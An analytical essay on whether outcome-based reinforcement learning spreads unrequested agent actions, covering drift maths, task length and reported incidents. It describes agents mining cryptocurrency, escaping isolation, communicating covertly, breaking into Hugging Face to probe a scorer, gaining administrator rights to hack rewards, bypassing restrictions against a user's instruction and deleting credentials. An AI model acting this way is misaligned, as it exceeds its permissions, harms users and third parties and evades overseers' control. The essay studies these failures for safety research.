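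On 19 of the 40 tasks, the causal importance of reasoning fell during training, and on 18 it was close to zero at the end. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Where the final reasoning scored low on both measures, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. Yu and colleagues suggest that such reasoning either explains the answer after the fact or is a by-product of training.

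The study is good evidence that training on outcomes tolerates useless text. But it suggests that such training doesn't multiply that text, because the more the reasoning lengthened during training, the more it tended to matter. The empty reasoning was also there from the start, since the instructions told the model to reason before answering. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little at first, it usually still mattered little at the end. Training reliably made the reasoning more important only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

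Text that looks useless can also contribute to the result. Reasoning models sometimes write passages with odd words and broken grammar that people can't follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reports that cutting the illegible parts reduced accuracy by 53%. Some of that loss may have occurred because the model had never worked from text with pieces missing, a doubt that also applies to the loan experiment. But the loss is large enough that anyone should hesitate to call a strange passage or command in a successful transcript incidental just because it looks like noise.

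### Which habits spread when training is varied

Developers train agents on many kinds of task at once, which affects which plans are reinforced and therefore which useless actions are reinforced with them. Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates. A trick that works on only one task can be reinforced by all of them if that is the only task, but by only about 100 if the updates are spread evenly over 100 tasks. A plan that works on every task can still be reinforced by all 10,000. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this point about a model's goals, suggesting that widely applicable patterns of thought might prevail because training reinforces them in more circumstances. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* similarly predicts that models will learn mechanisms that are simple and useful across all their training data.

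Most of this work is about reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader will reward and acts accordingly. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough diversity it dominates by the end even if it is very rare at the start. The relationship between its initial frequency and the diversity needed is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in initial frequency multiplies the diversity needed by roughly the same factor.

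Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turns such arguments into a mathematical framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, that quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

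These predictions depend on how well learning on one task carries over to the next. If reward-seeking learned on coding problems didn't carry over to medical questions, a model would have to learn it again there, and it would lose its advantage over local tricks. The results so far are mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

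Seeking reward raises reward, so ordinary learning would spread it. The habit of starting useless servers could also spread if it were part of something equally general. Varied training would spread the habit if the agent starts servers as part of a thorough approach that works on most tasks, but not if it starts them only as part of a trick for one web framework. Varied training is also more likely to include tasks where the habit lowers reward, for example because of a quota or a step limit. When tasks share parameters, lower reward on a few of them can make the habit less common on all of them.

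Reward-seeking and hitchhiking would also lead to different behavior in a capable enough agent. A reward-seeking agent that works out what the grader checks has no reason to start a server that the tests don't check, unless the server helps it pass. As such an agent improved, it should stop overreaching except where doing so increases its reward.

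## Whether longer tasks strengthen the effect

The last two premises of the hitchhiking argument are that longer trajectories contain more useless, unrequested actions and that overreach therefore increases with task length. Part of any such increase comes simply from the agent having more chances to overreach.

### More steps, more chances

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a side action, such as starting a stray server, at every step. The chance that an attempt of $H$ steps contains at least one is

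$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^H$$

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of overreach, the chance of at least one overreach is about 1% in a 10-step task and 63% in a 1,000-step task, even though the policy is the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also observes that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Someone who measured only the share of tasks with overreach would see a 63-fold rise and might blame training. Comparisons between short and long tasks therefore need the rate per step as well as the rate per task.

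A constant, independent risk at each step is a simplification. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running agents, call it a useful null model but not a confirmed law, because many real runs either go well or go badly wrong. An average rate of 0.1% per step over 1,000 steps could mean that 1% of attempts contain 100 side actions each and the rest contain none.

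An attempt's length limit is also a poor measure of exposure. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), raising the limit from 4 turns to 10 increased the share of unsafe episodes from 43.3% to 49.4%. If every permitted turn had carried the same independent risk, the share would have reached about 76%. But episodes could end before the limit, and an attacker was trying to provoke unsafe behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work.

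Even the error rate per step can mislead if most steps give the agent no chance to do harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with 98 agent actions but only two changes to the outside world, a renamed account and a message sent to the wrong person. The misdirected message is one error in 98 actions, or one in two external changes. If a newer agent reads twice as many files before sending the same message, its error rate per step halves although its conduct is no better. For stray servers, the best denominator is the number of times the agent could plausibly have started one.

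An attempt can also be long because the agent is struggling. The same paper notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into 80, so the longest attempts at a task may contain the most side actions for that reason. Other attempts are long because the agent doesn't stop once it has achieved the goal. In *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control devices, the share of goals that agents would have achieved if stopped at turn 10 was 19 to 45 percentage points higher than the share achieved in runs they had finished by then. The unneeded turns that followed gave those agents more chances to do something unrequested.

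### Noise from repeated decisions

Longer attempts can also increase drift. Suppose an attempt offers $k$ opportunities to start a server, each taken with probability $p$, and a single logit $z$ governs them all. Under trajectory-level credit, all $k$ choices share the same advantage $\hat{A}$. If the server is inert, the variance of the update from one attempt is

$$\text{Var}(\Delta z) = \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}^2]\,k\,p(1-p)$$

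This is the author's own extension of the earlier drift formula, and it is $k$ times as large. In the earlier example, 1,000 updates typically moved a habit's rate from 2% to between 1.3% and 3.1%. With ten opportunities per attempt ($k = 10$), the typical range is roughly 0.5% to 7.6%. The average across runs rises to about 4%, but about half of the runs end below 2% because the average change in the logit is zero. Most of the increase in the average comes from a few runs in which the habit grew a lot.

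The probability of a rare action also drifts in jumps. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that rare actions can produce disproportionately large gradients. If an agent has a 2% probability of starting a server, starting it once moves the logit 49 times as far as deciding once not to, so a few attempts can largely determine how common the habit becomes.

Some accounts overstate how fast this noise grows. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, corrected an earlier remark that variance grows with the square of an attempt's length, saying this is the worst case, in which the terms for different tokens vary together. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, prove that for final rewards between 0 and 1, variance grows at most in proportion to the horizon, provided the typical size of a single step's term does not also grow. This is because each step's term averages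 zero whatever the agent did earlier, so terms from different steps are uncorrelated. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the growth to a random walk and reports that subtracting a group average still leaves a lot of variance.

Dividing by length, as the original GRPO does, can reverse the growth. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that many open-source versions of PPO do something similar. A variant called DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out, which has the same effect when attempts are about equally long. The number of attempts matters too, since a fixed computing budget buys fewer long ones. If attempts become ten times as long and contain ten times as many opportunities, the variance of a plain gradient update to the server's logit changes as follows, by the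 author's own calculation:

| | No division by length | Division by length |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of attempts per update | 10 times as large | One tenth as large |
| Same computing budget per update | 100 times as large | Unchanged |

These figures do not carry over directly to real training. Wei and colleagues note that popular optimisers largely ignore the size of a gradient, so shrinking every update by the same factor changes little. The ratio of noise to useful signal then matters instead. Their upper limit on this ratio also grows in proportion to the horizon if the signal stays constant, although the signal grew as well in their simple control tasks.

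Their experiments suggest that longer horizons make trajectory-level credit less efficient. In a pendulum task, they compared GRPO with a form of PPO that relied heavily on a second network's estimates of future reward. GRPO took a lasting lead at 4 attempts per update in 5-step episodes, at 256 in 25-step episodes, and only at 65,536 in 200-step episodes. With language models and a PPO variant that relied less on those estimates, GRPO matched PPO at 256 attempts per update in single-turn mathematics and at 2,048 in terminal tasks of up to 64 turns. The language-model comparisons differed in model and task as well as length, and each terminal setting had only one training run.

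Very long tasks can also stop drift. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified task in which every step must be correct. If each step is correct 95% of the time, the agent succeeds in 60% of 10-step attempts but only 0.6% of 100-step ones. At 100 steps, about 95% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. The paper proves that, in this model, starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them needs exponentially fewer samples. An agent trained that way may acquire many of its habits before it attempts a long task.

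### When a wasted step hardly matters

When a useless action costs only the step it uses up, a generous step limit can make that cost very small.

Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and their finishing times are spread evenly over the permitted steps. With a limit of 10 steps, 5% of attempts succeed on the last one, so a wasted step lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points. With a limit of 1,000, it lowers the rate by 0.05 points. The number of attempts after which the average push against the action matches the typical noise is roughly

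$$n \approx \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss in success rate. For a server with a probability of 2% and one opportunity per attempt, that gives about 5,000 attempts at the short task and 51 million at the long one. These are the author's own calculations, for plain gradient updates.

If the opportunity instead arises once every ten steps, it comes up 100 times in the long task. The average push per attempt is then the same as in the short task, because the agent has 100 times as many chances to learn from a harm that is one hundredth the size. But the noise is ten times as large, so training needs about 510,000 attempts, each 100 times as long as in the short task.

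A wasted step matters more when the step limit leaves little slack. On *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 67.0% of tasks perfectly within 180 steps and 76.5% within 200, a gain of almost half a percentage point per extra step. On *SynthDCB*, extending the limit from 20 turns to 50 raised the GPT models' success by only 0.13 points, or about 0.004 per turn. Wasted steps can therefore reduce success more on a 200-step task than on a 50-turn task.

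Training on long tasks often leaves room for unnecessary actions. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that success stopped improving beyond a certain step limit on two benchmarks, while the cost of training kept rising. They also cite earlier work in which agents trained with many turns from the start reasoned redundantly and took unproductive actions. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes long sequences of poor actions early in training, after the agent has already gone off course. These sequences occur mainly in attempts that are going wrong, so they do not show that rewarding successful attempts reinforced wasted actions.

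Two further results are consistent with weaker correction on longer tasks, though neither study measured it directly. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents learned by imitating their own successes under limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. Agents with longer limits generally learned more slowly and behaved more randomly, while agents with a short limit often stopped too early. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents lost much of their advantage over the original model when they had few turns, and did worse than it on some tasks. Training had evidently not improved every step. The paper's conjecture is that the agents had learned strategies that need more turns to work, which would produce the same pattern.

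An incidental action can do harm other than wasting time, and that harm need not shrink as tasks get longer. If starting a server uses up a quota that the agent needs later, the loss can be just as large in a 1,000-step task, and a longer task may give the quota more time to run out. Longer tasks therefore weaken correction mainly for actions that barely reduce the reward, however much they harm the user.

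### When working style matters more

Longer tasks can also change how strongly success depends on the agent's general approach, and therefore how quickly side actions spread along with that approach. The thorough and minimal plans from earlier illustrate this if every step now has to be correct. The agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time under the thorough plan and 99% under the minimal one. It starts an average of three stray servers per 1,000 steps under the thorough plan and 0.5 under the minimal one.

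In 10-step tasks, the thorough plan succeeds 95% of the time and the other plan 90%. An agent that starts by using each plan equally often and imitates its successes for five rounds ends up using the thorough plan in 56% of attempts. In 100-step tasks, the success rates are 61% and 37%, and the thorough plan's share reaches 93% after five rounds. By the author's calculation, the rate of stray servers rises from 1.75 per 1,000 steps to 1.9 in the 10-step tasks and 2.8 in the 100-step tasks. The longer task speeds up the increase, but the rate can't exceed 3 at either length.

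The final rate can differ if task length changes which plan training favours. A tight limit on a short task might favour the minimal plan, which leaves half a server per 1,000 steps, while a long task favours the thorough plan, which leaves three. Persistence is a plausible real example of a style that long tasks favour. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that imitation training with a longer supervision horizon made agents keep going. This helped on tasks that required recovery from errors and hurt on tasks that agents could already solve. On one task that agents could already solve, doubling the horizon lowered successes from 5 in 8 attempts to 3 in 8 and lengthened the average run from 13.0 rounds to 23.1. Eight attempts are too few to establish the drop in success, but successful runs across the whole test also became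 longer. If persistent agents try more unrequested workarounds, training that reinforces persistence could also reinforce the workarounds, although those that sometimes succeed are also useful in their own right.

Longer tasks do not always strengthen the link. If the thorough plan's advantage comes from a single decision, such as choosing the right file, adding 900 routine steps does not change the gap between the plans. If the agent can detect and repair its mistakes, a careless approach may do nearly as well as a careful one. If stray servers mostly accompany confused, failing work, longer tasks may make them rarer by penalising the confusion more heavily.

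Without such a link, there is little reason to expect growth. In their experiment on internal features, Soubki and colleagues also tracked five features that were initially uncorrelated with correct answers. As expected from the zero result, these stayed close to their starting levels overall, despite some temporary changes. However, the experiment used short word problems, so it does not test long tasks.

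### Telling the explanations apart

Extra resources can become useful when a task is long enough. Suppose a server takes one step to start and then saves one step in every 50. It wastes time in a 40-step task but saves about 19 steps overall in a 1,000-step task. An agent that learns this will start more servers on long tasks and start them early enough to benefit.

Agents could overreach more on long tasks because they forget, even if training never reinforced incidental actions. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested whether agents still followed safety constraints when they resumed an earlier task. It found failures in seven models, with a rate of up to 11.5% for GPT-5.5. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites work on web agents whose success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history, mainly because they lost track of the objective and repeated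 themselves. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long attempts, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. However, Chen, Wang and Qu describe a simulated vending-machine business in which agents' breakdowns had no clear connection to when their context filled up.

The table gives the author's own predictions for each explanation. The small penalty in the last column is deducted from the reward each time the agent takes the action in training.

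| Explanation | Rate per step on longer tasks | Does the action have to be useful? | Variation between training runs | Timing within an attempt | Response to a small cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure alone | Unchanged | No | Small | Wherever there is an opportunity | Gradual fall |
| Drift | Up in some runs, down in others | No | Large | No consistent pattern | Falls once the cost outweighs the noise |
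| Correlated hitchhiking | Moves towards the rate of the winning style | No, but the style does | Small if the same style keeps winning | Wherever the style includes it | Falls eventually, but may rise first |
| Instrumental value | Rises as the action becomes more useful | Yes | Small | Early enough to pay off | Persists while the benefit exceeds the cost |
| Forgetting | Rises as the context grows | No | Small | Late, after the instruction | Falls if training includes equally long contexts |

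Few of these predictions are decisive alone. An agent that starts useless servers as part of a thorough setup might look much like one that starts useful servers early. A small penalty for starting servers would help separate the two, because the agent should eventually stop starting useless servers but keep starting sufficiently useful ones. Large differences between otherwise identical training runs would point to drift, but a style that becomes dominant in only some runs could also produce them.

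Lengthening a task does not make the average update to an inert action's logit positive, so it does not follow that training on long tasks generally strengthens useless overreach. Long tasks can, however, make training worse at removing actions whose only drawback is that they take a little time, and can speed up the spread of a successful style that happens to include them.

It is easy to mistake weaker removal of an incidental action for reinforcement of it. Suppose two copies of a model start a server the task doesn't require at 2% of opportunities. Training on short tasks cuts the first copy's rate to 0.5%, while training on long tasks leaves the second's at 2%. The second copy now does this four times as often as the first, although its training never strengthened the behavior. Only a comparison with the model before training would show this.

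## What overreach in real training runs shows

Public accounts of real overreach seldom include such a comparison. Investigators usually start from an alarming incident and work backwards through the logs. The logs can still show whether an action could have raised the reward, which helps to tell the explanations apart. Among the best-documented cases, only the account of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident includes rates over the course of training.

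### Cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained ROME, a coding agent, from one of the company's Qwen models. *Let It Flow* reports that early one morning, Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. It then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with training attempts in which the agent was running code. Without being prompted to do either, the agent had used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and, in one case, had opened a connection to a machine outside the company's network.

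The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. That label is hard to justify for the mining. ROME's training tasks used tests to determine whether an attempt succeeded, and mined coins don't help a program pass its tests. The coins could have had instrumental value only if the agent could spend them on something useful before the attempt ended, and there is no sign that it could. The outside connection and the probing of internal machines are more ambiguous. The team judged them unnecessary for the tasks, but they could have been precautions, since an agent that can reach more machines may find a missing file or package.

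Nobody has shown that training strengthened any of this behaviour. The team noticed it through firewall alerts rather than training curves, and the alerts recurred intermittently, "with no clear temporal pattern across multiple runs". Steady reinforcement should have made them more frequent during training. But the lack of a visible trend is only weak evidence against reinforcement, because large changes are hard to detect in small counts. Suppose the firewall had raised 5 alerts in the first half of training and 10 in the second. Even at a constant rate, at least 10 of 15 alerts would fall in the second half about 15% of the time.

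The recurrence across runs counts somewhat against drift, which should make a habit common in some runs and rare in others. It fits better with a tendency the model already had when reinforcement learning began. By then ROME had learned from about 300 billion tokens of attempts by stronger models in simulated environments, and from roughly a million more examples the team had generated with several expert models. The mining could have come from that data or from ordinary text about mining, which is plentiful online. Running the model from before reinforcement learning on the same tasks would test this.

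ROME is also an imperfect example of trajectory-level credit, because its training algorithm, a variant of REINFORCE, divides an attempt into chunks, each usually ending in a tool call, and assigns credit to chunks. A command that starts mining would therefore fall in a different chunk from the command that repairs the program. The team had already matched alerts to individual attempts, so it may have had the data to check whether mining was more common in successes than in all attempts at the same task. It used the logs to sort the incidents into risk categories, then created examples of safe behaviour for later training.

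### A model that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built for very long tasks that had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that the existing safety tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

Two of the incidents clearly served a goal. In one, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to recover their private solutions from the system that scored submissions, which could have improved its own score. In the other, the model had found a faster way to train a small language model for a public benchmark. The user had told it to post the result only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's rules called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access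 and then submitted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step. The submission broke the user's instruction, but it also completed what the benchmark presented as part of the task.

Some milder incidents look more incidental. OpenAI added safeguards, replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, and listed some of the actions the safeguards still missed. In one replay, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines, including some that belonged to other employees, "without a good reason to do so". In another, its commands had stopped responding, and it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop.

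Both of these incidents began with an obstacle, however. Searching for a missing item sometimes finds it, so the exploration may well be useful on average even if it achieved nothing here. A third incident is a better candidate for a useless action. To reach a command-line tool, the model started a second agent session with fewer restrictions, although the tool would have worked under the normal ones. But an agent with fewer restrictions is also interrupted less often, so the model could have picked up the habit in other tasks where it helped.

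OpenAI doesn't report rates for any of this over the course of training. The replays can't provide them, because OpenAI chose situations in which the model had already misbehaved. Comparing the new model with earlier ones doesn't isolate the effect of long training tasks either, since the new model was also more capable and more persistent.

The most specific evidence is that the model improved after OpenAI trained it to remember its instructions, which supports forgetting as a cause. Better memory would not obviously reduce a habit that was reinforced only because it happened to accompany success, unless the instructions had forbidden it. But OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and the memory training was one of several steps it took to reduce unwanted actions.

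### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but many found ways to communicate and get online. Hundreds then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report trace the behaviour partly to training.

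Two staff members of the evaluation nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the same incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack. They did not examine the earlier events in training, so the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone.

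To produce that evidence, OpenAI had monitoring models reread the reasoning and actions in past attempts, including attempts from training runs that had contributed to the research model. The results differ by type of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Trend during training | Could it raise the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, mostly by finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files | Rose | Yes |
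| Probing computer systems outside the bounds of the task | Rose | Yes, especially if the intended method did not work |
| Unauthorised communication of all kinds | Roughly constant | Sometimes |
| Serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data | Rose sharply | Yes, for agents that received useful data |

Probing is the clearest case of overreach that increased because it was rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a simulated social media site, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gained administrator rights and changed the time directly, for which it received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original and copied it. The agent briefly wondered whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We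 just need solve. Fine."

These are examples of reward hacking, in which an agent earns the reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. The zero result for inert actions doesn't apply to them, because the actions raised the chance of reward. In the first task, an agent that respected the limits of its interface could not have succeeded. Even a training method that measured every step's contribution perfectly would have reinforced the probing.

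Probing that is rewarded because it occasionally helps could still look useless in most tasks, like the spare server that rescues one attempt in a hundred. An agent that can't tell whether a task's tools are broken will learn to probe in every task, and an investigator who looked only at tasks with working tools would see a growing habit with no apparent purpose. OpenAI found that probing was particularly common when tools or internet access were missing or faulty, so its agents evidently could tell to some extent. This pattern is better explained by probing's instrumental value than by hitchhiking.

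The rising curve for probing is limited evidence. It covers part of one training run, and OpenAI presents it only as a rate, which could also have risen because attempts became longer or because more of the later tasks were broken. OpenAI also already knew which behaviours to look for when it searched the training attempts. *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (Huckins, 2026), an article for MIT Technology Review, quotes Eric Wallace of OpenAI's alignment team as saying that for almost every worrying behaviour in the evaluation, the team had found a related one in training that might have contributed. A determined search through millions of attempts will find something related to almost any behaviour. The individual examples of rewarded probing are stronger evidence because they show clearly what the agent did and why it was rewarded.

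### Messages that help somebody else

The communication began in May, when an agent in training could not reach the online files it needed for a spreadsheet task. While trying to get online through a shared internal service, it incidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing database file, reasoned that a different agent might have it, and left a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began adding their own.

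OpenAI attributes the idea of working together to a different part of training, in which agents use an official tool to divide up a task and exchange information. Agents had learned there that working together helps, and in rare cases they improvised ways to collaborate when the tool was absent. OpenAI says training then reinforced these improvised methods.

Reading a useful note makes an agent more likely to succeed, so it's easy to see how training reinforces reading. It's harder to explain why an agent would learn to write notes that help others, since its own reward doesn't change unless a useful reply arrives before its attempt ends. If the training compares attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, helping another attempt succeed even lowers the writer's advantage. In the earlier group of eight attempts with two successes, each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If a failing agent's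 note allows one more attempt to succeed, the group average rises and the writer's advantage falls to −0.77. For a writer that succeeds, the advantage falls from +1.73 to +1.29.

The growth in data sharing is therefore the best candidate for hitchhiking in the incident. Sharing could have spread as part of a general habit of using the message board, which helped the agents that used it. It could also have spread from the training with the official tool, where sharing information contributes to a joint result. Or agents may have shared data to get something in return. OpenAI's published rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show whether agents that shared data succeeded more often than other agents with the same task.

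Serious communication rose sharply while the overall rate barely changed, which helps rule out longer attempts as the only cause. Longer attempts should have increased both minor and serious communication. However, OpenAI plots serious communication on an enlarged scale, so it probably remained a small part of the total, and relatively few cases could have produced the steep rise.

The division of activity between the two models is also loosely consistent with reinforcement. OpenAI had trained the research model during the period when agents could reach the first message board. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the joint investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity in July. But the research model was also unusually persistent, and the share depends on how many agents of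 each kind were running.

### Difficult tasks and long attempts

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to find the message board and take part. OpenAI compared agents that ran the same finished model with different amounts of reasoning. Because the agents all had the same parameters, training cannot explain the difference between them, so this is not the predicted rise in overreach with task length. The extra reasoning gave agents more opportunities to explore, and those with impossible tasks kept going after they had exhausted the legitimate options.

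When a training task is impossible to complete within the rules, GRPO produces no learning signal as long as every attempt fails, however much the agents overreach. But if one agent in a group succeeds by breaking the rules, its attempt receives a large positive advantage and the honest failures receive negative ones. Training on impossible tasks can therefore only reinforce overreach, if it has any effect, unless the reward also depends on how the agent behaved. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess behavior and reward agents for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken.

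### Effort that brought no higher score

Much of the agents' attack on Hugging Face did nothing to raise their scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. They spent days looking for ways to satisfy or fool that check. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so the agents did all this, in OpenAI's words, "for no improvement on evaluation score".

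The agents' written reasoning suggests that they carried out the attack to get a higher score and were wrong about what would produce one. An agent that had only picked up useless habits from successful attempts would have had no reason to investigate the scorer. Someone who saw only the actions and the scores might conclude that the attack was incidental, because nobody had requested it and agents that already had the answer would have scored just as well without it.

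This useless effort also isn't direct evidence about reinforcement, because it happened in an evaluation, with no update afterward. In training, an agent that already had the correct answer would have succeeded whether or not it carried on, so the average update would have neither strengthened nor weakened the tendency to carry on, apart from any effect of the extra time. A mistaken theory of the scorer could therefore persist through training for a long time once an agent had adopted it, much as the useless reasoning about loan applications did.

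Some agents went further and risked failing their own task by joining experiments to gather information for the group. A reward for each agent's own success gives no direct reason to do this. Some of these agents may have done it partly because they thought they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose. Others appear to have adopted their peers' goals. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information that might be useful to the group. Training in which agents do subtasks for a shared result could plausibly generalise to this behaviour, but nobody has measured whether it did.

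### The first occurrence

Reinforcement can only strengthen what an agent has already done. Huckins points out that when agents first communicated or broke into infrastructure during training, no reward had yet reinforced that behaviour, so reinforcement can't be the full explanation. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the safety nonprofit Palisade Research, compares the agents to a person committing a first financial crime, who can see that fraud would be profitable without having committed it before.

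This is compatible with the hitchhiking argument, which explains how a rare action could become common and takes the first occurrence as given. Large training runs make first occurrences likely. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking some strange action in an attempt, it will take that action about ten times in a million attempts. Training then determines how that rate changes.

Earlier training can also make a first occurrence more likely by rewarding something related. No agent had earned a reward for leaving notes on that particular service, but agents had earned rewards for sharing information through the official tool. On OpenAI's account, the first note was a new action that drew partly on an existing habit of sharing information.

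Ladish's comparison with fraud also gives a stronger reason to doubt hitchhiking as an explanation for real overreach. People who commit fraud for the first time have usually worked out beforehand that they will gain from it, and the agent that left a note asking for a file similarly reasoned that another agent might have it. An agent that can plan like this will tend to take unauthorised actions that look useful, and if they work, training will strengthen them because they helped. Planning gives an agent no reason to start a server that it never expects to use. The more real overreach comes from planning, the smaller the share that hitchhiking can explain. ROME's mining is the hardest case to explain by planning, because nobody has identified anything the agent stood to gain.

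### Overreach in finished coding agents

Tests of finished agents offer much larger samples than incident reports. For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios in which a user makes a harmless request, and ran about 7,500 tests on four coding agents with six underlying models. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the company's database credentials. Three of the four agents deleted that file. Each scenario can be completed without overreaching, so none of the flagged actions was required.

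Agents overreached more often when the prompt didn't state what they were allowed to do. Qu and colleagues tested this in a separate set of 76 scenarios, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included that statement. For Anthropic's Claude Code running the Chinese model GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1%. With two other models, the rate rose from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500, where the scenarios also differed in four other respects. There the gap for GLM-4.6 was 2.6 percentage points.

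The software around the model, which Qu and colleagues call the agent framework, mattered even more. It decides which tools the model can use and when the model has to ask for permission. The same trained model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, an open-source framework that asks the user before continuing.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 10,000 runs across four frameworks and five models. Agents overreached in 19.5% of runs, and the rate for individual combinations of framework and model ranged from 4.8% to 57.2%. Of the variation the analysis explained, 56% came from differences between frameworks, 21% from differences between models, and 23% from particular pairings of the two.

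The two benchmarks measure overreach differently, so their rates should be compared with caution. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first benchmark and the highest in the second, where Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 42.8% of its OpenHands runs. The second benchmark counts any file that an agent adds or deletes without a request, even if the user would have been happy with the change. It also concentrates on the scenarios that most often provoke overreach and adds a little pressure to the prompts or files. Its rates therefore show how often the researchers could bring about overreach, and ordinary users would probably see less of it. The first benchmark has a milder version of the same problem, since two people who checked 50 of its runs agreed with only 19 of the 25 that the automatic rules had flagged.

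Neither benchmark tests the effect of task length. The first varies the size of the file collection and finds no significant effect, but an agent can tidy a large folder in a few commands. It also stops runs after five or ten minutes, depending on the framework, so it can't show what happens over hours or days. Every scenario in the follow-up has a main path of at least eight steps, so there are no shorter ones for comparison.

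The follow-up's long scenarios also measure overreach that saves the agent steps. Qu and colleagues gave each scenario a shortcut, which opens up at a point where the agent should decide whether to ask the user first. An agent that goes ahead without asking can finish well before one that takes the main path, so it might have learned to overreach because doing so was useful. The scenario with the credentials is closer to the stray server, although deleting every old-looking file is also quicker than inspecting each one.

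These rates are weak evidence of what training did unless they are compared with the model's rates before reinforcement learning. The surrounding software can also outweigh any difference due to training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal system prompt and framework could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, without any further training. A developer who changed the framework between two releases could easily mistake the result for an effect of training on longer tasks.

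Existing test data could still answer the narrower question of whether overreach is more common in completed runs than in failed runs of the same scenario by the same agent, because both benchmarks record completion and overreach separately for each run. If it is not, rewarding success on those tasks would not reinforce overreach through hitchhiking. If it is, the overreach either helped or accompanied something that did.

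## Whether finer credit removes the effect, and an experiment that could decide

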